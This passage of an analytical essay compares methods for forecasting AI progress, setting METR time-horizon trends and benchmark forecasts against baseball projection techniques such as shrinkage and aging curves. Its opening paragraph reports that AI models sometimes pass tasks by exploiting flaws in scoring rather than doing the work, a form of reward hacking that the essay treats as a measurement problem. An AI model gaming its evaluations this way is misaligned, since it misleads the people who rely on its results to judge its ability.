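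Cheating could cause this kind of difference. AI models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's previous set. METR checks suspicious runs and rescores them, but the proportion it misses may differ between short and long tasks, or between the two tests.

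Differences in skill among the people who set the task times could also affect the comparison. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the human times for the longest tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating recent growth.

Results for several older models on the new tasks would show how well the two series join. If the new horizons were all 20 percent longer than the old ones, a single correction would be enough. A ratio of new to old horizons that changed with the models' ability would be a bigger problem, because it would also change the growth rate.

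### Why the long-run rate did worse

If the 27 hours are roughly comparable, the true growth rate over the 20 months was about 2.85 doublings a year, or 1.14 above the long-run rate. When the true rate differs from the reference rate by b, the expected squared error of the shrunk rate is

w²·v + (1 − w)²·b²

With w at one half, the expected squared error is (v + b²)/4, compared with v for the recent rate on its own. Shrinking halfway therefore helps only if b is less than about 1.7 standard errors. In the six-model example, the standard error is 0.6, so the limit is 1.04 doublings a year. The actual difference was 1.14, slightly above the limit.

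In baseball, shrinkage improves accuracy overall across hundreds of hitters, some better than the league average and some worse, but an AI forecaster has only one growth rate to predict. If the pace of progress has permanently increased, the long-run average is too low for every forecast, and making more forecasts won't cancel the error.

The formula allows for a changing process through t². If the growth rate often shifts by large amounts, t² is large, w is close to one and the long-run rate has little influence. But a forecaster who estimates t² from a few steady years will underestimate it, and will shrink the recent rate too far toward the long-run rate when the pace changes.

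There is independent evidence that the growth rate changed. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a further speed-up, though METR said much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations. The possible causes matter when deciding whether to override a trend, but the formula uses only the size of the change and how often such changes happen.

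Shrinking toward the long-run rate means forecasting that the pace will partly return to normal. *METR Time Horizons* explicitly made that forecast, with a best guess of a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of the slowdown, though the forecast period has another year left.

### Why one case can't settle the weights

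The March 2025 result depends heavily on using four months as the recent doubling time. METR's range at the time was three to five months. The long-run rate gives 7 hours in every row below.

| Recent doubling time | Recent rate alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 102 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 15 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours | 11 hours |

A forecaster who started from three months and used equal weights would have predicted exactly the reported 27 hours, while a forecast from the recent rate alone would have been almost four times too high. Shrinkage could therefore have looked either excellent or harmful on the same evidence.

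Even someone who knew the true growth rate in advance would have had little reason to prefer either method. With a standard error of 0.6, the typical error in the growth rate is 0.60 doublings a year for the recent rate alone and 0.64 after shrinking it halfway. The difference is so small that which method comes closer in a single case is mostly luck.

A second test, starting from August 2025, adds little new evidence because it has the same endpoint as the first and covers 15 of its 20 months. It starts with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and uses ryan_greenblatt's three doubling times, for 2025, 2024 and the longer history, in place of Marcel's three seasons. Weighting the growth rates 5/4/3 gives a doubling time of 5.4 months and a forecast of about 16 hours for November 2026. The 2025 rate alone gives about 24 hours, which is closer to 27 hours.

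A proper test would forecast several benchmarks from many starting dates, using only the data available at each date. Even then, a speed-up that affected every benchmark in 2024 would count as closer to one event than to several. A forecaster who tunes the weights on this period will give recent progress nearly all the weight, and will be badly wrong if the pace then slows.

The formula is still useful for deciding how much to shrink now. In the March 2025 example, equal weights are right if true growth rates typically differ from the long-run rate by about 0.6 doublings a year. METR's later estimate of a 129-day doubling time equals 2.8 doublings a year, and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.3. Under the same assumption about true rates, the recent rate should now get 79 percent of the weight instead of half.

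Shrinking the 129-day estimate toward the long-run rate gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months, and shrinking it toward similar benchmarks gives 4.2. After one year, the two forecasts would differ by about 20 percent, much less than the uncertainty in any leading model's horizon.

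## Choosing the shape of the curve

A doubling time describes how fast AI time horizons are growing now. Forecasters who use it must also assume that the growth rate will hold, rise or fall. Baseball forecasters face a similar choice about how players change with age. Hitters improve in their early twenties and decline in their thirties, and an aging curve describes the average path.

### Two ways to estimate an aging curve

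The direct method is regression on age, which treats each player's season as one observation and fits a curve to performance at each age. According to Powers's lecture notes, *Projections*, this curve comes out too flat. Teams employ 20-year-olds and 38-year-olds only if they are very good, so the two ends of the curve come from better players than the middle.

Suppose half of a league's 30-year-old hitters have a wOBA of .350, the other half have .310, and every one of them loses 5 points a year. The group averages .330 at age 30. If the weaker half have retired by 35, the remaining hitters average .325. The regression then shows a loss of 5 points over five years, even though every player lost 25.

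The other method, which Tango championed, is the delta method. It takes the players who appeared at both ages 30 and 31, averages the change in their performance, does the same for ages 31 and 32, and adds up the average changes. Each change compares players with themselves, so differences in talent cancel out.

But the delta method makes the curve too steep. Players who have a bad year, often through bad luck, are more likely to lose their jobs, and then they have no next season to compare. Suppose every hitter has a true wOBA of .320 at both 32 and 33, and luck has a standard deviation of .021. If teams drop everyone who finishes below .300, about 17 percent of the players leave, and those who stay have averaged .326. They average .320 the next year, so the delta method shows a 6-point decline even though their true wOBA didn't change.

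### Filling in the missing seasons

One remedy is to estimate how the absent players would have performed. Nguyen and Matthews (2022) tried this in *Filling in the Gaps* with 2,323 hitters who reached the major leagues in 1985 or later. They measured OPS (on-base percentage plus slugging percentage) and counted any season with fewer than 100 plate appearances as missing. They used a statistical model to fill in each missing season between ages 21 and 39 five times, to reflect the uncertainty. The average hitter peaked at 26 with the missing seasons filled in and at 30 without them.

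They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated careers, where they knew the true curve. Removing a random quarter of the players at age 30 hardly changed the estimated curve. Removing players who had hit poorly up to age 25 raised it by an average of .019, and filling in the missing data cut that error to .004.

Schuckers, Lopez and Macdonald (2021), in *What does not get observed can be used to make age curves*, compared more methods, using simulated careers modeled on professional hockey. Their correction for missing data works in steps:

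1. Fit a curve to the seasons that players actually played, letting each player have his own overall level.
2. Draw a value for each missing season at random from around that player's fitted curve.
3. Refit the curve to the real and invented seasons together, draw the missing values again, and fit once more.

In some versions they also capped the invented values at the 75th percentile of active players of the same age, reasoning that anyone better would probably have been playing.

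The correction without the cap tied for most accurate with a curve that was fitted only to the real seasons and also gave each player a separate level. The two curves overlapped on real data from 2,276 hockey forwards. That makes sense, because values drawn from a fitted curve contain no new information about the curve. Most of the benefit came from comparing players with themselves. Nguyen and Matthews compared their corrected curve with a plain average of active players, so separate player levels alone might have moved the peak from 30 toward 26.

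Schuckers and colleagues also tested the quadratic curve, a symmetrical rise and fall that many earlier researchers had assumed. It matched the true shape worst of all the methods.

The exact peak age matters less for a one-season forecast than the effort spent finding it suggests. Marcel sets the peak at 29 and raises a 27-year-old's rates by 1.2 percent. With a peak of 26 and Marcel's rate of decline, the same hitter's rates would fall by 0.3 percent. For a hitter with a .320 wOBA, the difference is about 5 points, roughly a quarter of the variation luck causes in a full season.

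### Benchmarks that drop out

AI benchmarks also drop out of the record, though they do so when models become too good for them. Suppose the top score on every benchmark starts at 10 percent and rises 20 points a year, and a harder benchmark replaces each one when its top score reaches 90 percent. If the starting dates are spread evenly, the average top score across current benchmarks stays near 50 percent. Pooling the scores hides all the progress, just as pooling hitters of different ages hides most of the decline.

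Averaging each benchmark's yearly change avoids that problem but creates another. Scores usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the ceiling. If testers drop a benchmark as soon as it reaches 90 percent, the average leaves out its slow final years and is too high.

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this much as Schuckers and colleagues did, by estimating a separate difficulty for each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that these estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

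The parallel with aging fails on the question that matters most to a forecaster, which is when progress will level off. Thousands of finished careers show the age at which hitters decline, but there is only one history of AI progress, and it hasn't finished. Scores on many individual benchmarks have risen from near zero to near 100 percent and then leveled off, but only because few questions were left that models got wrong, so the plateaus are not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

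An analyst with data on thousands of baseball careers can also fit a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape. A flexible curve fitted to 15 AI models would mostly fit noise. AI forecasters therefore have to pick a simple shape in advance, and that choice can determine much of the forecast.

### Four shapes for AI progress

Let h be the time horizon in hours and t the time in years. The usual candidates are:

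- **Straight line**, h = a + bt. The horizon gains the same number of hours every year.
- **Exponential**, h = a·2^(gt). The horizon doubles g times a year, so its logarithm follows a straight line.
- **S-curve**, h = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. The inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per year, comes at t₀, when h is half of K.
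- **Faster than exponential.** The doubling time itself gets shorter. In the extreme case, a hyperbola such as h = a/(t₀ − t), the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

An exponential and an S-curve can be almost identical for years. In this example, the exponential doubles every four months, and the S-curve starts at the same pace but levels off at 100 hours. Both pass through one hour in year 2.

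| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.0 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 7.5 hours | 0.1 |
| 4 | 64 hours | 39 hours | 0.7 |
| 5 | 512 hours | 84 hours | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4,096 hours | 98 hours | 5.4 |

By year 4 the S-curve is 39 percent of the way to its ceiling, but one measurement could not distinguish it from the exponential if the error were as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, about 0.93 doublings. A year later the exponential is six times as high as the S-curve. The early data don't show where the ceiling is either. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours instead of 100, the S-curve would reach 60 hours in year 4, within 7 percent of the exponential.

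The scale also matters. Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and a forecaster could mistake the end of it for the start of a plateau.

### An S-curve for time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had also tried an S-curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

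Their curve fitted well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they had chosen the curve to minimize squared error in minutes, while METR minimizes it in the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, the early models have little effect on the fit. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes adds 16 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-5's 137 minutes adds almost 19,000. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons fall in the one-to-four-hour range where, as *How to game the METR plot* points out, METR had only 14 tasks.

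The S-curve conflicts with the recent trend on a logarithmic scale. An S-curve's growth rate, in doublings per year, falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the inflection point, but the horizon's measured growth rate was higher in 2025 than in 2024.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for why growth might stop. They split AI ability into the skill of the basic language model and the skill it gains from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 introduced that training in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and reasoning multiplies the value of the basic model:

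h = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for the basic model and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the first technology was slowing just as the second began to grow quickly, so their combined growth looked like a single exponential. Further growth would need another breakthrough of similar size.

The paper includes a theorem about a simpler version, in which ability is the product of several S-curves that take off one after another. Growth is exponential at first, slows each time a curve levels off, and stops when the last one does. Each S-curve's growth rate falls from the start, so the overall growth rate can only fall, and this version can't reproduce the speed-up since 2024. The fitted version can, because reasoning adds almost nothing until it arrives.

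Ge and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their analysis. They tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, their models had more parameters than METR's, and they called the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimize different things. They said they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to make a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

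### How the S-curves did

The simple S-curve implies a low ceiling. It reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If GPT-5 lies on the curve, the ceiling is therefore below about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that, at 4.9 hours, but the February paper didn't include it.

Even the lower bound of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling, and the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is almost six times the ceiling. METR's change of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

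The two-part model did better, but its projection was also far too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. At seven months per doubling, that exponential would have reached roughly 5 to 7 hours by then, depending on whether it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5. Reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling, so the projection could at most roughly double after that, to between 10 and 14 hours.

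The exponential that the paper criticized was too. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, it gives about 10 hours for November 2026. The year's results are strong evidence against a plateau at five hours, but they don't show that growth is exponential.

### How long do trends last?

Scott Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepted that every exponential levels off eventually but argued that people keep announcing the end too early. He ranked the February paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of forecasts that solar power installations would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilize.

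A list of premature predictions that a trend would level off can't show how often such predictions are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones. Alexander does mention one trend that stopped, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, then stayed at about 3,500 kilometers per hour when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe AI similarly, with growth lasting as long as new technologies keep arriving.

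Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend. The law predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least s more years is T/(T + s). He dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is seven, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

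The result depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and growth in time horizons sped up in 2024. With two years elapsed since then, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of another change within the next two years. It doesn't indicate whether that change would be a slowdown or a further speed-up.

Knowing the causes would be better, as Alexander and Ge et al. both say. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, forecast a return to seven-month doublings on the grounds that the fast growth would fade once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR studied only one company, so this is limited evidence about the field.

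### Faster than exponential

The data are just as compatible with acceleration. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results by jointly estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon. All four predicted the existing results about equally well, but their average forecasts for two distant milestones were very different.

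| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

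A forecaster who reports only the first row and its interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In a separate analysis, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in those times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14 percent, which is small compared with the gaps between the rows.

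A commenter objected that METR has data back to 2019 and that most of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. When the author added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, but all of them fit poorly around a visible bend where growth sped up.

Errors in estimating how long the longest tasks take people could also create a false curve. A statistician who works with METR noted in the comments that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. If the estimates for the rest are too high by a growing factor, horizons will seem to accelerate. If they are too low, real growth will look like a plateau.

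The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The data barely moved the estimated date from where the starting assumptions had put it.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the strongest claim for a hyperbola. It measures AI against people by finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to the human one. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than 800,000 years, but it fell to 35.9 minutes when the author assumed that well-paid people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The point where two nearly parallel curves cross can move enormously when either one shifts a little, so this measure is a poor basis for choosing a hyperbola. The author's date for AI reaching human level moved much less, from early to late 2026, and the author treated the exercise as a case for better human data.

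### Backtests of benchmark scores

A curve that fits the past can still forecast badly, so a better test is to hide the later results and predict them. Much of the early work, including a prominent 2024 study by Owen, predicted scores from the computing power used in training, not from the date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Owen's study as finding that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve as computing power grows, and that forecasts are especially hard before a score reaches the steep part. To use this method a year ahead, a forecaster first has to predict how much computing power the next models will use, which adds a second source of error.

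Later results were mixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably. The 2026 paper's own method gives a model an expert's written solution and measures how well the model predicts each successive piece of the text. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step, so this measure improves before the test score does.

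Using it, Patel and colleagues predicted accuracy at up to 18 times the computing power of their starting point, with about half the error of other methods. If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, an 18-fold increase would take about two years. However, Patel and colleagues predicted later stages of a training run from earlier ones. Such predictions would help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they would be much less useful to an outsider forecasting next year's models, which may use new methods.

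In the same paper, as in Tango's work, a few inputs predicted nearly as well as many. Patel and colleagues combined up to 80 of these measures to rank 18 models on tests the models hadn't yet taken. Using all 80 gave an average rank correlation of .81 with the true order, and using just three gave .78.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its conversion from capability scores to time horizons by fitting it to a random 60 percent of the models and checking it on the rest. The capability score explained 85 percent of the variation in log horizons, more than most single benchmarks, whose median was 62 percent. But this doesn't test forecasting, because with a random split the fit can use later models to predict earlier ones.

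A year of new data now allows a rough test of the paper's straight-line forecast. In late 2025 the best model, GPT-5, had a capability score of 2.65, and the trend was 0.55 a year. The paper's conversion, in minutes, is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For October 2026, C is 3.20 and h is about 23 hours. Working backward from the paper's projected score of 4.4 for October 2028 gives a C of 3.30 and an h of 33 hours. METR's reported 27 hours lies between the two estimates, within about 0.3 doublings of each. Starting from GPT-5's score, the paper's 95 percent interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67 a year, gives 16 to 36 hours.

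This is impressive for such a simple method, but it is one forecast, and some luck was probably involved. The conversion came from METR's older tasks, and the capability trend may have been too slow, because Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Errors in the two could have offset each other.

The most systematic backtest is one Epoch AI published in April 2026. It tested eight curves on four measures of AI ability, including the capability index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The forecasts went up to 12 months ahead, and Epoch AI chose the error over six months as its main score before running the test.

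On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test didn't settle the growth rate. A single straight line was best on the fourth measure, WeirdML.

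None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test provides no evidence against an S-curve. The winning two-line method also benefits from hindsight. There were no reasoning models before o1 appeared in September 2024, so until then the method would have produced the same forecast as a single line. A forecaster using it in the summer of 2024 would have missed both the jump and the faster growth. After o1, several more models had to come out before anyone could estimate the new slope.

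### Two forecasts one year ahead

The published horizons allow a small comparison of curve shapes in two one-year forecasts. The first starts in February 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, and its target is Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later. The second starts in November 2025 from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, and its target is 27 hours in November 2026. Each straight line passes through the horizons of the starting model and an earlier one (GPT-4 for the first forecast and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the second). The accelerating curve is a quadratic through the logarithms of all three horizons.

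| Shape | February 2026 (actual 12 hours) | Error in doublings | November 2026 (actual 27 hours) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in hours | 1.5 hours | 3.0 too low | 10 hours | 1.4 too low |
| Exponential, 7-month doubling | 3.2 hours | 1.9 too low | 16 hours | 0.7 too low |
| Exponential, 4-month doubling | 7.9 hours | 0.6 too low | 39 hours | 0.5 too high |
| Accelerating curve | | | 68 hours | 1.3 too high |
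| Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve | | | under 4.6 hours | at least 2.6 too low |

The four-month exponential was the most accurate both times, though it missed by a factor of about 1.5. Its first miss may be smaller than it looks, because other reasonable methods put Opus 4.6 nearer 8 hours than 12. Four months was a fair doubling time to choose in advance, since it was the middle of METR's range in March 2025.

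The seven-month exponential has the same shape but did much worse in the first year. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, compared with the 2.4 times that seven-month doublings would have produced. Over a single year, choosing the right growth rate mattered about as much as choosing the right shape.

Both forecasts come from a period of unusually fast growth, and the S-curve would have done better if progress had stalled in 2026. But a distant ceiling makes little difference to a forecast one year ahead. Starting from 27 hours with a doubling time of 4.6 months, an exponential reaches about 165 hours in November 2027. An S-curve with the same starting point and early growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000 hours reaches about 145. By November 2029, the exponential reaches about 6,100 hours and the S-curve about 860.

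With a ceiling as low as 100 hours, however, the S-curve would reach only about 69 hours in a year. A forecaster who expects a sharp slowdown within the year therefore needs evidence of a specific obstacle near the current level, because METR's measurements are too imprecise to reveal a nearby ceiling in time.

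## How expert forecasts of AI progress have done

People who forecast AI progress can use evidence that a fitted curve leaves out, such as news of a training method or an opinion about which tasks are hard. This evidence helps only if their forecasts are more accurate than the curve's. Several groups have made numerical forecasts that are now old enough to score.

### Early forecasts were too low

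In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7 percent to 12.7 percent by June 2022. A year later Steinhardt reported that the actual score was 50.3 percent. The forecasts were also too low for MMLU (57.1 percent forecast, 67.5 actual) and for a video-recognition test (73.0, against 75.3). They were too high for a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading inputs (70.4, against 66.6). MATH had come out only months before the forecasts, so nobody could have fitted a useful trend to its scores.

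The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests on world events. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups gave low probabilities to the advances AI went on to make.

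| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster general progress in AI could explain all four outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be. But the forecasters weren't pessimistic about every technology. They were too optimistic about the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

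Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which simple formulas predict well, so the result is weak evidence about how the trend formula would have done on the AI questions alone.

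The superforecasters may have given low numbers because they learned their habits on other subjects. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* argues that a rule such as "things will change more slowly than you think" works well for short-term questions but may mislead on longer ones. Forecasters with the wrong habit can even have better track records. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, 82 percent of decades will pass without one. In those decades, someone who always forecasts zero will have a better record than someone who gives the correct odds.

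Most forecasts in surveys of AI researchers are for dates too distant to score. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when AI would write high-school essays was 2026, but chatbots could do that by 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A revision that large in one year suggests the earlier figure was not a firm estimate.

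### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A better test began in December 2024, when the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 entries with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The entrants were experts only in a loose sense. About 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the entrants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

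The questions covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. The starting scores below are the highest scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, while the survey was open.

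| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two. The respondents' uncertainty was about right. On average, 81 percent of their 80 percent intervals contained the outcome, though fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals.

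Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test at the end of the year differed somewhat from the one people had forecast.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly a coincidence. When o3 came out, the record score jumped from 2 percent to 24 percent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30 percent too low before the jump and around 10 percent too high afterward. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked entrants had answered before o3 and 275 after. The median of the two groups combined happened to be close to the right answer.

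### Comparing the survey with a trend

The median forecasts missed the results on the four benchmarks scored as percentages by an average of 10 points. Predicting no change from the starting scores would have missed by 30. But that is a weak baseline for AI, as repeating last year's batting figures is for baseball.

A trend needs at least two scores from different dates, so the comparison can't be made for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which had come out only weeks before the survey. The other three benchmarks were slightly older. The teams that released them reported best scores of 12.2 percent on OSWorld in April 2024, and 17.5 percent on Cybench and 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified that August.

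Extending a straight line through percentage scores can produce a forecast above 100 percent, so it is safer to extend the log odds of each score, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log odds rise in proportion to capability. On OSWorld, the log odds rose from −1.97 to −1.13 in eight months, or 1.27 a year. Another year at that rate would raise the score from 24.5 percent to 54 percent. The SWE-bench calculation below starts from 55 percent, the record just before o3.

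| Benchmark | Outcome | Median forecast | Own trend | Trend shrunk halfway to the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 95% | 94% |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 90% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 60% | 54% | 65% |
| Mean error, in points | | 13 | 14 | 8 |

The forecasters and the separate trends were about equally accurate. Pulling each growth rate halfway toward the average of the three, as a baseball forecaster would, cut the error to 8 points. Starting the SWE-bench trend from o3's score instead raised its projection to 99 percent but left the average error at 9 points.

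This is a small test. Each trend rests on two scores, which different teams may have obtained with different software, and three benchmarks from the same year are not independent trials. The halfway weight is also arbitrary, although it matches the one used earlier for time horizons. Still, a crude baseline that anyone could have computed in December 2024 would have beaten the median forecast from several hundred interested people.

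### Why the forecasters missed

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, and a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts for it. Epoch AI found that many had reasoned loosely from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the scores. Others thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores because they would invite scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

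For OSWorld, the more cautious respondents argued that language models struggle with images. Few people knew at the time that much of the benchmark didn't need a graphical interface. Both groups gave more weight to a plausible obstacle than to the scores.

The forecasts for SWE-bench were too high despite sensible reasoning. Respondents pointed out that companies trained their models for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI was puzzled that the record stopped near 81 percent, since models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems it ran. The shortfall might be due to chance. On RE-Bench, by contrast, some respondents made an avoidable error by forecasting scores above 1.82, the highest possible average across its seven problems.

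The Epoch AI analyst who wrote the review had also forecast too high. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50 percent by the end of the year and thought 75 percent was not unreasonable. He later concluded that he had given too much weight to o3. Part of o3's apparent jump came from who ran the test, since OpenAI measured its score at 24 percent and Epoch AI's own tests gave at most 18.7 percent.

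### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58 percent of their 80 percent intervals contained it.

Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI put the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting figure. The old figure therefore explains about 40 percent of the gap, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times, so a simple trend would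 also have been too low.

Three more questions with clear outcomes were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes is .26, slightly worse than the .25 from answering 50 percent every time. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent new weapons threats, but a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria by helping people who had only basic training.

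Respondents clearly overestimated only one outcome, public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 percent to 2 percent, but it rose to about 0.6 percent.

Accuracy on benchmark questions is little help in deciding who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. The good benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for the respondents' median date of 2030, although the AI Futures Project suggested that, taken naively, they put the world on track for it.

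### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark score and forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. Her forecasts for 2026 are easier to compare with a trend because she explained how she used one as her starting point.

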